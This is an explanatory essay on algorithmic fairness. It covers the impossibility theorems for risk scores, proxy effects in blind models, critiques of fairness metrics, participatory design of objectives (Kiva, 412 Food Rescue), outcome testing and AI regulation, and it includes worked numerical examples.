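The table shows an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group and a model that gives only two scores, 0.7 (high risk) and 0.2 (low risk).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, new arrest | 420 | 280 |
| High-risk, no new arrest | 180 | 120 |
| Low-risk, new arrest | 80 | 120 |
| Low-risk, no new arrest | 320 | 480 |
| Share of the group with a new arrest (base rate) | 50% | 40% |
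| New arrests among high-risk defendants | 70% | 70% |
| New arrests among low-risk defendants | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 180/500 = 36% | 120/600 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 80/500 = 16% | 120/400 = 30% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet someone in group A who is not arrested again is almost twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as someone in group B who is not arrested again. If the court changed the labels in group B to match group A's error rates, it would label 336 people with a new arrest and 216 without one as high-risk in group B. People labelled high-risk would then have a 61% chance of a new arrest in group B and a 70% chance in group A.

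Chouldechova gives an equation that explains this. Let $p$ be a group's base rate and $v$ the share of its high-risk defendants who have a new arrest. The model correctly labels a fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group as high-risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each of these people there are $(1-v)/v$ false positives. Dividing by the fraction of the group with no new arrest, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

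$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives. Base rates differed in the Broward County data on COMPAS, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested within two years, though unequal policing may account for some of the difference.

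Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores of any kind. Let $u$ be a group's average score among people with no new arrest and $w$ the average among people with one. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,u+p\,w=p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{u}{1-w}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

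If $u$ and $w$ are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect ($u=0$ and $w=1$). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to a judge's own risk estimates as well as a computer's.

The importance of the conflict depends on the consequences of a label. If a high-risk label adds 30 days in jail, people with no new arrest spend an average of 10.8 extra days there in group A, compared with 6 in group B. Chouldechova shows that this difference always equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, here 30 × 0.16 = 4.8 days. If a high score led to help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour group A.

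### Parity by hair length

A model can also meet a fairness condition in a way that is hard to defend. American employment law restricts both intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) and neutral rules that have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group (disparate impact). To satisfy both restrictions, some methods use sex or race during training but not as an input to the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) tested how such a model behaves without that input.

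In one simulation, a company had hired only on work experience. Men had about 11 years of experience on average and women about 5, so the company had hired far more men. The women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women nearly did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

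The hair-length example is artificial, but the researchers found the same pattern in records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme. Admission rates for men and women were within a percentage point of each other, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other applicant data predicted gender only weakly, with a ranking accuracy of 0.59. When the researchers trained for parity, 43 applicants in the test data went from acceptance to rejection, five of them women.

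Suppose an applicant has a probability $q$ of deserving admission according to the labels. Reversing the most accurate decision for that applicant reduces the expected number of correct decisions by $|2q-1|$. The reduction is 0.1 for admitting a woman with $q=0.45$ and 0.6 for admitting one with $q=0.2$. Admitting women just below the threshold and rejecting men just above it therefore narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy. A developer can do this by setting a separate threshold for each group, but a model without gender as an input can only estimate it from other features, so some of the changes go to the wrong people.

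Lipton and colleagues prove that, with accurate probabilities, setting a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as any blind method (one that ignores group membership when making decisions) that accepts the same share of each group. Separate thresholds also never place a weaker candidate above a stronger one from the same group. In the admissions data, the women's acceptance rate was 71.4% of the men's before any correction. The blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

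The proof treats the recorded labels as correct. If those labels reflect biased past decisions, some of the accuracy a developer gives up was only agreement with the bias. Separate thresholds may be illegal in some settings, and people disagree about when they are just, but they at least make the difference in treatment visible and open to debate.

Hidden differences in treatment can also affect applicants' choices. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton explain that the blind admissions model used applicants' fields of interest as clues to gender. It favoured people in fields with more women, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields with fewer, such as machine learning. This put women in fields with fewer women at a disadvantage, and a woman who learned how the model worked would have had a reason to apply to a different field.

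### Goodhart's law again

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, argue that anyone who trains a model to satisfy a fairness metric must assume an exception to the law, in which the metric remains a good measure of fairness after it becomes a target. They examine when this assumption is plausible, using examples such as a deadly disease whose preventive treatment has severe side effects.

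Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in group A will get a disease, because many of them live where nutritious food is hard to find, and 100 of 1,000 in group B will. With a perfect test, doctors would treat exactly those 300 people. Demographic parity with the same number of treatments would require them to treat 150 people in each group. Fifty people in group A would go without treatment they need, and 50 healthy people in group B would suffer the side effects. Demographic parity would therefore harm the group that was already worse off.

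Requiring equal error rates would avoid this mistake, since a perfect test meets that requirement, but it can cause another. Suppose the best available test finds 90% of cases in one group and 70% in the other, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. Changing the decision threshold cannot make the test more informative for the second group. A developer can equalise the rates by ignoring the test for a random quarter of the first group and treating a random tenth of those people. This procedure finds 70% of cases in both groups, with false positives still at 10%. It now misses 20 more of every 100 sick people in the first group, and nobody in the second group is better off.

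Philosophers call this the *levelling down* objection to equality. The objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places, because a place that one candidate loses goes to another. Weerts and colleagues also describe a case in which a separate threshold works well. If managers' prejudice lowers the appraisal scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount, lowering that group's threshold by the same amount corrects the error. An employer needs evidence of how the gap arose to know whether this is the case, and the metric does not provide it.

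### Distance from a just world

Fazelpour and Lipton trace these failures to a way of reasoning that political philosophers call *ideal theory*. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and judges the real one by how far it falls short. Researchers who use fairness metrics do this on a small scale when they suppose that some rate would be equal in a fair world, measure the gap and change the model to close it.

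Fazelpour and Lipton argue that measuring the gap between groups leaves out much of what a decision-maker needs to know. Black and Asian students in the United States have both faced discrimination, but compared with white students, Black students are under-represented in higher education and Asian students are over-represented. Both differences violate demographic parity, so a rule that only enforced parity would reduce the number of Asian students admitted. To decide what to do, a university has to know how each difference came about.

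An organisation using a fairness metric also has to know what it is responsible for. If poor schools leave some applicants with fewer qualifications, an employer's hiring rates will reflect that even if the employer judges everyone accurately. The rates don't show whether the employer, the schools or the government should act, or whether a lower hiring threshold would help those applicants in the long run.

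As in the example of Uber's drivers, an injustice may produce no gap between groups. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts of each case. Other injustices affect groups that developers do not usually compare, as when managers mark people down for their height or weight. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) argues that metrics based on equal opportunity suit decisions about what people deserve, but not decisions about need. An employment agency that wants every jobseeker to have enough to live on should look for people who have less than that, and equal error rates do not guarantee that it helps them.

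This view also changes the meaning of the impossibility results. A court can choose its predictions, but the defendants' circumstances and the arrest records come from a society with a long history of injustice. According to Fazelpour and Lipton, the proofs show that one decision-maker cannot remove every disparity at once through its own predictions, not that fairness is impossible. The court still needs a reason from outside the mathematics to reduce one disparity before another.

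Fazelpour and Lipton instead favour starting from an actual complaint, looking for its causes and asking who is able and obliged to change them. This is sound advice but much harder to follow than a formula. They give no procedure for it and say that it will depend on human judgement for the foreseeable future.

### Fairness over time

A fairness metric usually describes one set of past records, but a decision can affect people for years. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that people should judge a policy by the whole path it takes, as well as by the state it is meant to reach.

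In one study of lending, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Suppose a bank reaches demographic parity by lending to more people in a disadvantaged group, and these new borrowers each have a 60% chance of repaying. If repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 10, their scores rise by 2 points on average. If default instead subtracts 30, their scores fall by 6 on average. The bank's approval rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the policy makes it harder for the group to borrow later.

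The effect of a fairness rule also depends on whether other organisations follow it. In a simulated job market, only some employers followed a demographic parity rule, and applicants chose where to apply based on their chances of being hired. Suppose 80 people from a disadvantaged group apply to a company that follows the rule and 20 to one that doesn't. If the first hires 16 and the second hires 4, both have hired 20% of these applicants, and an auditor who compared only the rates would see no difference. Some versions of the rule worked better than others when few employers followed it, but they also segregated the workforce by concentrating disadvantaged workers at the employers that complied.

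Two fairness conditions that are incompatible today may also become compatible over time. A simple model of the labour market suggests that a temporary policy taking account of group membership could create circumstances in which equal treatment later produces equal results.

Fazelpour and colleagues propose three things to examine in a policy's path. The first is its timing, including the harm people suffer on the way to a better state. The second is robustness, or whether the policy still works if the world differs somewhat from its designers' expectations. The third is the choice of what to include in the model of society, which is partly a moral choice and benefits from a range of perspectives. They offer no general rule for weighing these against each other. They also accept that long-term models are sensitive to their assumptions, so the lending and hiring results show only what could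 happen.

### Is fairness a property of an algorithm?

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call it a "category error" to treat fairness as a property of a technical tool, because they see it as a property of whole institutions such as courts and workplaces. For example, a developer may guarantee that a risk score's thresholds produce equal detention rates, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others.

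After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. Within a given county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this difference in how judges responded to them.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), the chapter that includes the evidence from Kentucky, reviews about a decade of work on fairness and finds that it has prevented little harm. One of its main examples is hiring software. The makers advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product can identify good workers. Journalists who tested one video interview tool found that it gave a candidate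 a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

A useless tool can pass a test for bias. A hiring program that invites a random 30% of applicants to an interview invites 30% of every group, so it satisfies demographic parity. It also rejects 70% of the good candidates and invites 30% of the bad ones in every group, so its error rates are equal across groups. Narayanan argues that employers use such tools partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose people, and calls a fairness correction to one of them "a bandage for a bandage".

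Many of the other harms in the chapter also have little to do with unequal rates. People wrongly accused of welfare fraud through software needed a way to appeal, and in the Netherlands the scandal over false accusations led the government to resign. In 2016, journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. In Narayanan's view, no definition of fairness can settle how far a company must make up for centuries of inequality, which is a question for democratic politics.

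In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) distinguishes *formal* fairness, which concerns only the moment of decision, from *substantive* fairness, which concerns the social conditions around it. Green argues that reformers should reduce the inequalities that lead up to a decision and the harm that follows for people who fare badly in it.

In the court example, if better housing or fairer policing brought the two base rates together, the court could have calibration and equal error rates at once. If a high-risk label added 3 days in jail instead of 30, the gap in average penalties would fall from 4.8 days to about half a day, even with the same model. Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. But equal base rates may take decades to achieve, and until then the court must still choose which condition to give up.

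### What the metrics are good for

Critics accept that fairness metrics have a use. Fazelpour and Lipton call many of them useful diagnostics that can alert people to a disparity worth investigating. Narayanan agrees but would never use them as constraints, and credits public scrutiny with several improvements. Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements, and a British police force altered a custody tool after concerns that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods. The ProPublica figures and the hospital audit's comparison of Black and white patients' health also measured disparities, and without them few people would have known to investigate.

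Courts and regulators also need something they can measure. American employment guidelines treat a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a warning sign. If an employer's test passes 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 67%. Selbst and colleagues stress that this comparison is only the first step. The employer can then argue that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can reply that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

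A fairness metric is well suited to finding such an alternative, and the search need not reduce accuracy much. Research on public policy problems, including housing inspections in San Jose, found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Lipton and colleagues compared ordinary models with separate group thresholds on five public data sets. The ratio in the table is the share of the protected group that the model selects, divided by the share of everyone else that it selects.

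| Prediction (groups compared) | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: ratio | Separate thresholds: accuracy | Separate thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 0.85 | 31% | 0.85 | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing (marital status) | 0.89 | 82% | 0.89 | 100% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 0.82 | 88% | 0.74 | 100% |
| Employee leaves (marital status) | 0.87 | 65% | 0.86 | 100% |
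| Customer leaves (marital status) | 0.80 | 49% | 0.79 | 100% |

In three of the five cases, the thresholds equalised the groups while lowering accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The larger drop for credit cards probably overstates the loss needed to equalise the groups, because the researchers set the thresholds to match the accuracy of a blind method that did badly on those data.

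Where the law forbids separate thresholds for different groups, a developer can use a fairness metric to choose among equally accurate models that do not take group membership as an input. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy and equal error rates can still misjudge different people, so the developer has to examine more than the metric. An employer using a hiring test must also show that it is related to the job, and a program that picks applicants at random would not meet this requirement even if its rates were equal across groups.

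## Deciding and checking what a system should optimise

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit and wants a model to choose which claims its staff should check before paying. The city aims to pay everyone who qualifies the right amount on time. Its engineers could train the model to predict which claims contain errors, and judge it by how many errors the checks find. But that score would not measure delays, and a tenant whose correct claim waits three weeks for a check may miss a rent payment.

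Thomas and Uminsky propose using several metrics together, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving the people the system will affect. The version of their paper published in 2022 added outside audits to these proposals.

### More metrics and outside checks

Several metrics are harder to game than one. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for awarding bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring. The city could similarly count the correct claims it delays and the people who give up claiming, as well as the errors it finds.

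People's own accounts can reveal that a metric has stopped working. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for these departments, and others kept patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a 21-point gap is a good reason to investigate.

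An outside auditor can look for such gaps, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) found that AI audits remain so poorly defined that a company's claim to have had one is hard to verify. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues argue from experience in other fields that oversight depends on rules that let third parties take part effectively. An auditor of the city's model would need the claims the model passed as well as those it flagged, because errors in the passed claims would otherwise stay hidden.

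A good result also proves less than a bad one. *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on facial recognition audits, argues that an audit can justify halting a product's deployment but cannot by itself justify deploying it. It recommends that auditors begin by asking whether the product's use is ethical.

### Why the choice remains

*Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out that reporting every available metric does not show which ones matter. Suppose the city tests three versions of its model on 10,000 claims.

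| Version | Wrong payments stopped | Correct claims delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 400 |
| Middle | 70 | 250 |
| Light | 50 | 100 |

Moving from any version of the system to another improves one measure and worsens the other. Economists call such options *Pareto optimal*. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) note in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that there are many such options, and that choosing among them is itself the question of fairness.

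The city could combine the two figures into one score:

$$S = \text{payments stopped} - w \times \text{claims delayed}.$$

Somebody has to choose the weight $w$, which is the number of wrong payments the city would let through to spare one person a delay. Once $w$ is chosen, the calculation is exact. The strict version is better if $w$ is below 1/6, and the light version is better if it is above 1/6.

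No value of $w$ makes the middle version the best choice, because it beats the strict version only when $w$ is above 0.2 and the light version only when $w$ is below about 0.13. A weighted sum can therefore rule out a reasonable compromise whatever the weight. If the city instead aims to stop as many wrong payments as possible while delaying at most 300 correct claims, it will choose the middle version.

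Kloumann and Tygert suggest that when people disagree, setting limits may be more robust than optimising a single number. They compare this to medicine, where a doctor runs many tests and tries to bring the results into normal ranges instead of maximising one "health score". But choosing a limit is also a value judgement. For example, a limit of 200 delayed claims would select the light version. Kloumann and Tygert also accept that one number may be enough for a simple task, such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner.

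### The ethical matrix

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, and the philosopher Hanna Gunn proposed a table called the *ethical matrix* for finding out what to measure. According to *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022), a core argument of O'Neil and Gunn's paper is that many problems with AI come from a mismatch between the designers' metrics and the true objectives of the people concerned.

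The auditor first specifies who will use the system, on whom, and for which decisions. As O'Neil explains in *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, each affected group then gets a row in a matrix, or several rows if its members have different concerns. Ideally, representatives of each group describe what success and failure would mean to them, and these concerns become the columns. For every cell, the participants discuss how important the concern is to that group, how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. A small matrix for the city might look like this.

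| Group | A correct claim is delayed | The model keeps picking the same people | Money goes to people who don't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants with steady wages | Serious: some would miss the rent | Minor: their claims seldom change | Minor |
| Tenants with irregular wages | Serious and likely | Serious and likely: each change in income looks like an error | Minor |
| Staff who check claims | Moderate: more complaints | Moderate: wasted checks | Serious: managers blame them |
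| Taxpayers | Minor: some emergency housing costs | Minor | Serious |

A single row for all tenants would have hidden the repeated delays that people with irregular wages face.

The auditor next measures the concerns to see which are real and urgent. In *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), O'Neil compares the resulting metrics to the dials in an aircraft's cockpit, with "redlines" marking the limits the operator must not cross. For example, the city might require that no more than 2% of correct claims from tenants with irregular wages wait longer than a week.

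O'Neil describes the matrix as subjective and imperfect, a way to check that nobody has ignored an obvious problem. It does not settle whether the tenants' row should outweigh the taxpayers'. O'Neil imagines that it would have led makers of facial recognition software to discover, before release, that their products worked worse on women and people of colour. That is plausible, but it is a guess rather than a test of the method.

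### Kiva's staff choose their indicators

Kiva is a non-profit through which people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its website recommends loans to lenders, which affects who gets funded. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues ran three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments to find out how the organisation could tell whether its recommendations were fair (*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, 2026).

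Each workshop had two one-hour sessions, one on search results for a new lender and one on emails to existing lenders. The employees listed everything that mattered for fairness, picked the three most important factors and discussed how each would affect borrowers, lenders and Kiva's local partners. The researchers sorted the results into three kinds of justice:

- *Interactional justice* concerns how Kiva treats and portrays people. The indicators include the emotion conveyed in borrowers' photographs, because a clear picture of a smiling face may attract money for reasons unrelated to need.
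- *Procedural justice* concerns how Kiva makes decisions. One indicator is the share of lenders who search for themselves instead of relying on recommendations. An employee worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans were most deserving.
- *Distributive justice* concerns who gets what. The indicators include the risk to lenders compared with the benefit to borrowers, and people's own views on whether the result was fair.

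Comparing funding rates across groups would have covered only part of this list. Each workshop agreed on three key indicators, but the employees found it hard to combine them into an overall judgement, and nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others.

No borrowers or lenders took part in the Kiva study. The researchers relied on employees to represent both groups, because privacy prevented access to lenders' details and reaching borrowers in many countries raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. This may have influenced the results. One of the most popular indicators was lender conversion, because employees argued that lenders who keep coming back will eventually fund more borrowers. Their argument treats conversion as a proxy for borrowers' welfare, which borrowers might have questioned. Kiva's dashboard of indicators is still to come, so the study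 shows what staff would measure, but not whether measuring it makes lending fairer.

### Food donors, drivers and pantries set the weights

A project in Pittsburgh let people set the objective themselves. Volunteers for the non-profit 412 Food Rescue drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which meant deciding how far a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need.

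Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked over a year with 23 participants from staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation, and a program learned a model of that person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then choose whichever of the two represented them better. Ten of the 15 who reached this stage chose the learned model. One chose his own rule, although it matched only 76% of his answers against 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

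For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the *Borda rule*. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. The participants also decided how much influence each group should have. On average, they gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. In this invented example, everyone within a group agrees.

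| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby pantry | Distant pantry | Shelter |
| Recipients | 24 | Distant pantry | Nearby pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Nearby pantry | Distant pantry | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Distant pantry | Shelter | Nearby pantry |

The nearby pantry wins by 154 points to 135. If each group had 25 votes, the distant pantry would win by 150 to 125, so the result depends on how much influence each group has.

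People can also manipulate the vote. If the recipients pretended to like the nearby pantry least, it would lose 24 points and the distant pantry would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, people gain nothing by lying if the system takes a separate vote on each choice between two options and counts only which one they prefer. However, this gives someone who cares a great deal no more say than someone who hardly cares.

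When Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. Participants generally considered it fair and trusted it, though one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty. A test on past donations can show where the food would have gone, but not whether fewer people would have gone hungry.

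The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for these people, who seldom knew where the food came from. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely.

### Testing against the real outcome

Even a carefully chosen objective may not serve the task, and only the results can show whether it does. The city could let the model select claims in some randomly chosen offices, keep the old method in the rest, and compare how many tenants fall behind with the rent. In a *staged roll-out*, every office eventually gets the model, but in a random order, and the offices still waiting serve as the comparison. This is easier to defend when the city could not train all its staff at once anyway.

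Such tests need many people. If 10% of tenants fall behind under the old method, the city needs about 3,200 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 8% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 13,500 to detect a drop to 9%. Assigning whole offices raises the number further, because tenants at the same office tend to have similar landlords and rents. With 320 tenants per office and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, detecting the drop to 8% would take about 42 offices in each group instead of ten.

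Some outcomes also become clear only after the city has replaced the model. An eviction, for example, may harm a child's schooling for a decade. The city can count eviction notices in the first year, but these are a proxy for the lasting harm. It should therefore name its main outcome before the trial and keep following the tenants afterwards.

A cheaper check can continue while the model is in use. If the model passes 10,000 claims a month, staff could check a random 100 of them. After a year, they could use those 1,200 checks to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. The checks would also supply labels for the kind of claim that the model never selects. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that oversight must be able to detect when its own measures are losing accuracy. Random checks can do this for errors, and a survey of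 tenants can do it for delays.

### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 with duties that apply in stages, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Annex IV, the developer of a high-risk system must document "what the system is designed to optimise for" and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit its intended purpose. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess whom the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them, before they first use it.

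These rules require developers to write down how the objective relates to the system's purpose, which makes a mismatch easier to see. They don't require developers to test the system's effect on the real outcome. Developers of benefits systems assess their own compliance, and their documentation goes to regulators on request rather than to the public. The Act's preamble suggests that public bodies could involve representatives of affected groups, but no article requires it.

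American rules are narrower or voluntary. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, which compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require checking whether a tool finds people who can do the job. The risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 is broader but voluntary. It recommends that organisations regularly reassess their metrics and determine whether a system achieves its purpose and should go ahead.

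A legal settlement can set firmer targets. After the US Department of Justice sued Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements, the company agreed to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. According to *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for California's legislature, the targets tighten over time and an independent monitor checks them.

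### The power to refuse

Inviting people to help design a system can make it seem more legitimate than it is. If the city had already decided to cut its benefit budget, officials might later cite tenants' help in setting the limit on delays as consent. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory projects vary widely and lack shared principles, so it is hard to tell from the word "participatory" alone how much power participants had. In Pittsburgh, participants could decide how to weigh distance against need, but 412 Food Rescue already wanted an algorithm.

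Participation can include the power to reject a system. Lee and colleagues mention a scheduling algorithm for Boston's schools that was meant to reduce racial disparities. It neglected other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped it after families objected. They had to stop it from outside, after the developers had built it. A city could give a panel of tenants the right to reject a model before the city signs a contract, and to suspend the model if it crosses a redline.

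Such a panel can be wrong or prejudiced. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided who would receive dialysis in the 1960s and favoured patients it considered socially valuable, largely on economic grounds. Rejecting a system also leaves the existing method in place, and in Pittsburgh that method sent most of the food to a fifth of the recipients. A panel therefore needs to see how the current method performs before it votes, and it should include people whom that method serves badly.
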